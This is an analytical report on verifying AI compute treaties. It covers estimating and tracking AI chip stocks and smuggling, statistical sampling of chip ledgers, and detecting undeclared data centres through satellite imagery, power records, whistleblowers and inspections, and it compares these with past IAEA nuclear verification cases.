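Nobody has published a full comparison of declared chips with chips made and sold, since no government collects worldwide declarations, but Epoch AI's ownership data allow something close to it. Using these data, Koopmanschap and Barten trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, both smaller known companies and unknown ones.

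Koopmanschap and Barten write of "chips", but the figures appear to be in H100-equivalents. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake that had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia hardware twice. It reported that the mistake had inflated the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5%, which implies a total of roughly 20 million in the same unit. The double counting was in the "Other" category and was as large as the production error in the illustration. Koopmanschap and Barten give no date for their figures, so their 3.36 million may still include the mistake, in which case the correct number would be about 2.4 million.

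Comparing figures in different units can create a false gap. Epoch AI estimates that the chip company Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. An official who compared sales in H100-equivalents with a declaration in chips would wrongly conclude that 1.2 million chips were missing. It is safer to compare the number of physical chips of each model first, then convert any difference to H100-equivalents.

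"Traced" here means that Epoch AI estimated what each company bought, not that it followed individual chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts estimate how that half divides among them, and Epoch AI adjusts the shares using each company's capital spending. For 2025 it raised Amazon's share of Nvidia's sales by one percentage point and lowered Google's by one before making further changes. Nvidia chips make up about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, so one point is about 130,000, enough for four 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP. The estimates could expose a company that declared only half its chips, but probably not one that left out 5%.

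Most of the "Other" chips are unlikely to be hidden. Epoch AI lists their main owners as neoclouds, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that run their own hardware, and scientific laboratories. The largest neocloud, CoreWeave, probably owned more computing power at the end of 2025 than xAI, which had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents. CoreWeave alone may therefore account for a fifth of the category.

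Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. It is a judgement, not a calculation, and it assumes that the 15.7 million chips are where their owners say they are. But a company whose purchases are well known could hide some of its chips too.

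These figures are for the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. A 5% error would then be 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so the percentage error has to shrink each year to keep the absolute error from growing.

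### Counting at the factory

The number of chips made is easier to check than the number in use because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC fabricates the chips and does most of the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that no alternative exists at a comparable scale. A chip therefore appears in the records of its designer, fabricator, packager and memory supplier.

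An official can compare the number of chips a designer reports with its suppliers' delivery records. If each chip of a given model needs eight stacks of memory and suppliers delivered 8.8 million stacks for that model, that is enough for 1.1 million chips. A designer that reported only 1 million would have to explain what happened to the memory for the other 100,000, perhaps as faulty parts or unused stock. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a similar check, in which Epoch works out the memory, packaging and silicon wafers that its own chip sales estimates would require and compares them with outside estimates of supply.

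The comparison can be rough when outsiders make it. In early 2025 Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging capacity to predict that Amazon would produce 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which explains Epoch AI's sales figures, puts shipments at about 2 million. TSMC's order book would have resolved the discrepancy.

Much of the present uncertainty arises because chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so You et al. often divide revenue by an estimated price. AMD disclosed that its AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024, and its main model sold for between $10,000 and $15,000. At those prices, $5 billion could represent anything from 333,000 to 500,000 chips. Amazon does not sell its Trainium chips, so there is no sales revenue to divide. You et al. start from 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two data centres, assume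 that these are about half the total, and estimate a total of 2 to 3 million. The difference between the low and high estimates is about 670,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 20 large training runs.

Epoch AI reports that most of its 90% intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 25% for each chip model or quarter. If their errors were independent, 25 equal estimates would add up to a total accurate to about 5%, like the production figure in the illustration. The errors are not fully independent, because a wrong assumption about Nvidia's prices would affect many quarters at once. Epoch AI has most confidence in its Nvidia figures, since Nvidia has also disclosed shipments of its two main chip families.

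A government with the power to demand shipping records could remove most of the uncertainty about the number of chips from AMD, Amazon and Nvidia. Huawei's output is harder to check from outside China. Estimates of its 2025 production range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis), though the lower figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. An error in Huawei's total would therefore hardly affect a worldwide comparison of declared chips with chips made, but it could be the main source of error in a comparison for China alone.

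### After the first sale

Counts become less reliable once chips leave the manufacturer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that designers usually record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that builds servers. Assembly and installation can then take weeks or months. If TPUs take one month to reach their racks, then at the sales rate of the third quarter of 2026, about 670,000 H100-equivalents would have been counted as made but would not yet be in any data centre. Declarations therefore have to cover chips in warehouses and in transit, as well as unsold chips, which Epoch AI's main figures leave out.

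Scrapping is even less well documented. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that most of the stock is new and the effect is probably small. This is reasonable for estimating the industry's growth, but when declared chips are checked against the number made and sold, an uncertainty of 1% in 20 million chips is 200,000 chips, enough for six large training runs.

Older chips pose a similar problem. Epoch AI's records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than two years old would make up about 16% of it, or more than 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Their first owners may have sold them to small companies that no analyst follows.

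Resale across borders affects national balances most. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer combines customs records with domestic production, and estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Customs records are imprecise because their categories cover much more than AI chips. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, from the trade statistics website OEC, uses a code for all processors and controllers. World imports under that code fell by 15% in 2023 while sales of AI chips surged, so most of those imports were evidently other products. OEC also describes Hong Kong, the largest importer, as a hub for re-exports, and chips that pass through a hub may be counted in two countries' imports.

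### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are missing from the export records of the country they leave and the import records of the country they enter, which throws off both countries' balances. The main concern is restricted Nvidia chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Most of these chips were probably counted under "Other" in the ownership data, because their first buyers were outside China.

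Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. One started from reports of diversion, the removal of chips from legitimate trade. Court cases and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing hardware. Half of that is in one US indictment, which accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI lowered the total because many of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

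Estimates of the number of smuggled chips depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. If half of the alleged hardware arrived, that is 141,000 H100-equivalents. The true total would then be about 176,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, 560,000 if they detect 25%, and 1.4 million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its full model, which treats each case separately, gives a median of 530,000.

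Epoch AI's other estimate started from resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the amount each might sell, then allowed for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 chips, but the volume per seller is little more than a guess, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for most of the period.

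Two earlier estimates overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
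| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker support than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. A mistake by CNAS could therefore have carried over into the other two.

Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the value per chip in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Part of the gap could have causes other than smuggling, because countries classify goods differently and may disagree about the origin of a shipment that passes through a third country.

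Records of individual shipments capture far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation in the United States, shows how a balance works for a single owner. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Investigators can therefore ask about the remaining 50,000 or so, which could be in storage, at a site that Nvidia did not visit, or in China.

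Chinese authorities may know about many smuggled chips that American officials have lost track of, and could declare them under a treaty. An American regulator working alone would not have those declarations, and 660,000 H100-equivalents are enough for 20 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP.

### Following each chip from the factory

Shavit proposes to avoid much of this estimation by having the countries that produce chips account for every one. Officials would record each chip in a ledger, starting at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the same approach as following new chips through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored facility, with a general presumption against transfers to anyone outside the system.

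A ledger identifies each missing chip and its last known holder. The company that last signed for the chip would have to produce it or name the next holder. If officials relied on a statistical balance instead and found a gap of 50,000 chips, they would not know whether smuggling or a bad price estimate had caused it.

The testing stage needs particular attention because a factory could record working chips as failures and sell them privately. Inspectors would therefore have to count rejected chips and watch their destruction. Chips could also be stolen during transport, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that theft becomes more useful to a violator as a violation requires fewer chips. They do not expect anyone to build a secret factory for advanced AI chips in the next few years, because such a plant is too large and complex.

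Koopmanschap and Barten consider this kind of tracking technically sufficient for new chips. Their analysis assumes that governments do it properly, and does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's work. It also does not cover chips made before the ledger began. If total computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, those older chips would provide 40% of it after one year and 16% after two, but their number would fall only as they wore out.

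### Random inspections

Nobody could inspect 20 million chips, so Shavit proposes checking a random sample. Let f be the share of chips on the list that are missing. The chance that one randomly chosen chip is present is 1 − f, and the chance that n chips are all present is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The number of checks needed depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the length of the list.

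| Missing share | Missing chips on a list of 20 million | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 million | 29 |
| 1% | 200,000 | About 300 |
| 0.16%, enough for one 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s | 32,500 | About 1,840 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | About 30,000 |

Sampling can detect much smaller shortfalls than subtracting retired and declared chips from the number made. With a good list to sample from, officials would need fewer than 2,000 inspections to notice 32,500 missing chips. To notice them by subtraction, they would need more precise production and retirement figures than anyone has achieved.

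When inspectors find that a chip is missing, they still have to establish why. If 2% of the ledger's entries were wrong for innocent reasons, such as an unrecorded move between buildings, 1,840 checks would turn up about 37 of these errors and only three of the hidden chips. Inspectors would have to resolve all 40 cases to know which three mattered, and each innocent error would take almost as much effort to resolve as a violation.

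A worldwide sample is also a poor check on any one company. An owner of 100,000 chips would face about nine of the 1,840 inspections. If it had hidden 1% of its chips, the nine inspections would have only a 9% chance of revealing this. Applying the 1% standard to each owner takes 300 inspections per owner, or 300,000 for a thousand owners.

Shavit proposes sampling mainly to find out what chips have been used for. The same formula applies, with f as the share of chips used in a prohibited run. If an operator used 32,500 of its million chips for such a run, about 91 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The check succeeds only if that chip still holds a hash of the model's weights saved during the run.

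All these probabilities assume that the missing chips are on the list. For that, the list has to:

- come from production records, with an entry for every chip from every maker, including older models;
- give each chip an identity that its owner cannot copy onto another device;
- name the current holder and location, so that inspectors know where to go;
- keep chips that owners report as scrapped, lost or exported until someone has verified what happened to them.

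The verifier must also choose the sample, and the owner must not learn the choice early enough to borrow a missing chip or bring it back from elsewhere. Visiting several sites on the same day would stop an owner from moving the same chips from one inspection to the next.

A maker's list of keys could identify the chips that have keys, but it would also need to record who holds each chip and where it is. Hidden chips that are missing from the list reduce the chance of detection. If 35,000 chips are hidden and all of them are on a list of 20 million, 1,711 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 7,000 of the 35,000 are on the list, the chance falls to 45%, and if none are, it is zero.

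## Can undeclared data centres be found by other means?

Inspectors can find undeclared chips by finding the building that houses them. A data centre needs power, cooling equipment and staff, and each can leave evidence that the owner does not fully control. This evidence is usually enough to find large data centres that nobody is hiding. Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a data centre starts to look like an ordinary commercial building, and a government could perhaps hide one several times that size if it tried.

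*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods partly by how much help they require from the suspected country. A foreign government can use satellites without permission, but it needs the country's consent to send inspectors.

### Satellite images

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that is often visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten compare this equipment for data centres of three sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but must remove some 10 megawatts of heat, usually with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Such equipment is unusual on a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

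| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Other users with similar power demand | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Large hospitals, cold stores | 10 months |
| 100 | 100 kW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Mid-sized businesses | 8 years |

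The times assume 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. The detection limit depends on power rather than computing speed, so more computing capacity fits under it as chips become more efficient. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, a 10-megawatt building can hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s.

The main evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes from a program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in a small sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish the limit precisely. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge relying on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

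Searching a whole country is harder than classifying a sample, because ordinary buildings vastly outnumber data centres. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to investigate.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that analysts who don't know where to look may be unable to find even data centres of 50 to 100 megawatts or more, because the buildings can be too generic. This need not contradict Clymer's result. An analyst may be able to recognise a 10-megawatt data centre in a given image, but not find it when searching a whole country.

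Satellite images are a good way to check what companies announce about known sites. One study followed a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork neared completion only around August. At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Epoch AI used the visible cooling equipment to estimate a power capacity of 200 to 500 megawatts, a range that includes the published figure of 300.

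Undeclared data centres are easiest to find during construction. A data centre typically takes 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation, and overhead images can show the cleared ground, the foundations and sometimes the planned layout of the racks. Once the roof is on, little changes outside. Satellites that detect heat may help find finished buildings. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish details 3.5 metres across, so the Federation of American Scientists expects it to pick up useful signs of data centres. However, heat from a building would not show whether the computers inside were training a model.

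### What open searches have found

Epoch AI has mapped AI data centres using satellite images and public documents. An early search, limited to large sites, found facilities housing 15% of the world's known AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing power at 86 sites. The two percentages may not be directly comparable, but the increase suggests that the early figure was low partly because Epoch AI had searched so little of the world.

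Much of the missing 56% may be in ordinary data centres that Epoch AI has not yet examined, so the figure is not an estimate of hidden computing power. Epoch AI explains in 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports, rumours or existing databases. Many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

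Open searches can also work in less transparent countries. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 had the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had projected for July, Horinger would have about 77,000. However, Epoch AI knew where to look, so the estimate is little evidence of how likely it would be to find a secret site of the same size.

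### Electricity records and permits

AI data centres often draw nearly constant power, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. An electricity company could search its records for this pattern. At 10 megawatts, the search would also turn up factories, ordinary data centres and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. At 100 kilowatts, an AI site would be one of very many similar customers.

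Searching grid records for undeclared data centres requires the cooperation of electricity companies, and a foreign government could order its companies to refuse. An operator could also keep a site out of those records by generating its own power, but the generators can be visible in overhead imagery. Combining records and imagery is more useful than relying on either alone, because a building that looks ordinary may have unusual power use, and imagery may show unusual equipment outside a building whose grid use is ordinary.

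Permits and company filings can reveal a site before it opens and help analysts interpret what they see. In Memphis, the local electricity company had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for a planned substation at the Colossus data centre. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that another substation of similar size would also supply about 150 megawatts, and the company's later announcement supported this estimate.

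Comparing a site with its permits can also expose discrepancies. By the same account, xAI expected permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but a flight over the site in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. An image from October showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines the authorities had approved by then. The extra turbines were discovered because people already knew about the site and paid for a flight over it.

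Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden sites in suppliers' public statements and private documents. Paper records can in principle reveal a site of any size, but small sites leave fewer traces because they need fewer permits, suppliers and employees. A company hiding a site from its own government has to deceive local officials and suppliers, whereas a government hiding one can keep the records secret or falsify them.

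### Employees and whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a building is for, which an image or an electricity bill rarely does. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include monitoring where AI researchers work, since a secret laboratory would have to recruit some of them.

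The chance that someone reports an undeclared data centre depends on how many people know about it. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 87% with 200 people but only 18% with 20. These figures are illustrative, and assuming independence tends to overstate the chance of a report. A government could choose loyal staff, watch their communications and threaten their families, which would make all of them less likely to report the site. It could also tell most of them that they were working on something else.

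A whistleblower can report an undeclared data centre without the government's permission, but needs a safe way to make contact and somewhere to go afterwards. Investigators have to check the report, because a former employee or a rival country may have reasons to lie. A precise address and a description of the equipment are much easier to check than a rumour.

### Inspections at short notice

An inspector inside the right room can recognise even a small cluster, so how small a cluster inspections can find depends on how well inspectors can choose where to go. If one site is hidden among 10,000 plausible buildings, 20 random inspections have a 0.2% chance of finding it. If satellite images and tips narrow the list to 40, the chance rises to 50%.

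The notice period matters most for small sites. An operator could drive away a container of 100 chips overnight, but 10,000 H100s fill about 1,250 servers, which would be difficult to remove in a day. Even if the operator managed it, inspectors might still find the power lines and cooling equipment. Inspectors could also secure the exits on arrival and use satellite images to look for vehicles leaving during the notice period.

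A country has to let inspectors in, and it may have honest reasons to object, such as military secrets in the same building as the data centre. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered no more than three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from abroad.

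### Deliberate concealment

The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. They accept that this range is very uncertain because researchers have done little work on concealment.

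Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined one extreme case: a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It would need 150 to 200 megawatts and, by their estimate, 75 to 100 sealed capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. To see whether a satellite could detect the heat, they estimated how much it would warm the passing water:

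warming = power ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

A 200-megawatt cluster would warm the water flowing past it by about 0.3°C, assuming a current of 0.17 metres per second, a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres. Natural variation is at least as large, so satellites would probably fail to detect the cluster in most open coastal waters.

Underwater microphones might detect the hum of an undeclared underwater data centre's transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at similar frequencies, and the microphones would probably have to be inside the host country's territorial waters. Identifying the source would probably require an underwater vehicle with sonar, which the host country could detect or refuse to allow.

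An undersea cluster would be much harder to hide during construction than in operation. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables the cluster would need. Satellites can track these ships and monitor the shipyards able to build the cluster's capsules. The cluster would also need frequent repairs. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be an easier way to evade a treaty. This is plausible, but it means the most worrying hidden sites are on land, where no comparable study has measured the chance of detection.

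### Training at several sites

A large training run can be split across data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that several AI laboratories already train models this way, which helps them get enough power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* found that a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, would be technically feasible. The sites would still average more than 400 megawatts each, so splitting a run this large would not make it hard to detect.

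Training over the ordinary internet could involve much smaller sites, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that the largest models trained this way had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* predicts that developers willing to pay more could train at a much larger scale across many small sites, though it extrapolates far beyond any published run.

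If a training run can be divided among sites, inspectors have to find sites much smaller than one that could host the whole run. For example, 100,000 H100-equivalents could be split among ten buildings, each at the 10,000 limit. Scher and Thiergart therefore think officials may have to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000 chips, and they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings.

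Dividing a training run among several sites also gives investigators more chances to find one. If they have a 5% chance of finding each of ten sites, and the chances are independent, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. Finding one exposes the whole operation only if it leads them to the others. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that technicians who visit many sites could report them and that inspectors might find evidence linking one site to the rest.

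MIRI's researchers have changed the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues to require registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if the cluster is slower than they are. MIRI estimates that this change would nearly double the cost of a secret distributed run and require five times as many sites. It considers such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret, but MIRI drafted the treaty, and nobody has tested its judgement against a real attempt at concealment.

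### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

Nuclear inspectors have also faced the problem of incomplete declarations for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Until the 1990s, the agency's routine inspections mostly checked whether the declared material was where it should be.

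Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, and accounted for the declared nuclear material. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium for weapons, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the routine inspections did not cover.

The programme came to light after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers to search. A defector had described the enrichment work. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September, another team found documents in Baghdad about the weapons programme.

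One of the main enrichment plants, at Tarmiya, shows how a large site can escape notice. It had no security fence of its own and received its electricity through an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but foreign intelligence agencies had not recognised them as a nuclear plant before the war.

### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that October. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the list was complete. South Africa had produced highly enriched uranium for years, so inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much the plant could have made.

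The method works because enrichment does not create or destroy uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb. Whatever goes into the plant must leave in the product or the waste, or remain inside. If F is the amount of uranium fed in, and x_F, x_P and x_W are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste, the amount of product is

P = F × (x_F − x_W) ÷ (x_P − x_W).

A small error in an old measurement of enrichment waste can look like missing bomb material. If the waste contains 0.30% uranium-235, 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) yields about 4.6 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium. If the waste contains 0.35%, the yield is about 4.0 kilograms. The first calculations for South Africa showed apparent discrepancies, and inspectors had to examine the operating records in detail to resolve them.

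In March 1993, President de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The enriched uranium from the weapons had gone back into the stock that South Africa declared, so its list of nuclear material could be complete even though it omitted the weapons programme. Inspectors then visited former weapons sites, interviewed staff and examined more records. They also watched workers disable two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert, at a site that a Soviet satellite had photographed in 1977.

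The IAEA reported later in 1993 that it had found no indication that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. The evidence was consistent but did not prove that the declaration was complete. The IAEA's judgement depended on South Africa opening its records and letting inspectors visit places they had not chosen in advance.

North Korea's first declaration failed a similar test. The country claimed to have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, but in 1992 the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. In February 1993, after the United States supplied satellite images, the agency demanded access to two undeclared sites. North Korea refused to let inspectors in and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

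### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's governing board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997 to make undeclared programmes easier to find. Each country decides whether to adopt it, and more than 140 have. Besides nuclear material, these countries have to report uranium mines, related research, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and exports of certain specialised goods. If one country reports an export that the buyer has not explained, inspectors have a reason to ask about it.

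Inspectors can also visit more places with less warning. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a nuclear site they are already visiting. They can wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for traces of nuclear material. They may also ask to take samples at a place the country has not declared. The protocol does not give them an unlimited right to search, but a country that cannot allow the sampling must make every reasonable effort to answer their question another way.

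An AI treaty could copy much of this. Countries could declare data centre construction and imports of specialised cooling and network equipment as well as chips. Inspectors could compare the declarations with suppliers' records, satellite images and tips.

Nuclear inspectors can find particles of enriched uranium in dust samples years after they were left, but there is no good equivalent for data centres because chips leave almost nothing behind when they are removed. An empty hall with a large power supply might once have been used to train a frontier model or to host ordinary websites. The chips themselves may also hold no record of an old training run, unless they were designed to keep one.

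The amount of compute that matters is also less stable than the amount of nuclear material. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough that a bomb cannot be ruled out, and the real requirement changes little because it depends on physics. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to keep reducing the compute needed for dangerous abilities. A search that is sensitive enough for one year's threshold may therefore miss smaller data centres that matter a few years later.

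South Africa had also ended its weapons programme and wanted other countries to believe it. A government still competing to build the most capable AI would have much less reason to open its records. However, AI inspectors could have better evidence of production. The IAEA had to rely heavily on the plant's own logs to estimate South Africa's production, but for most AI chips, companies outside the country using them hold much of the production record.
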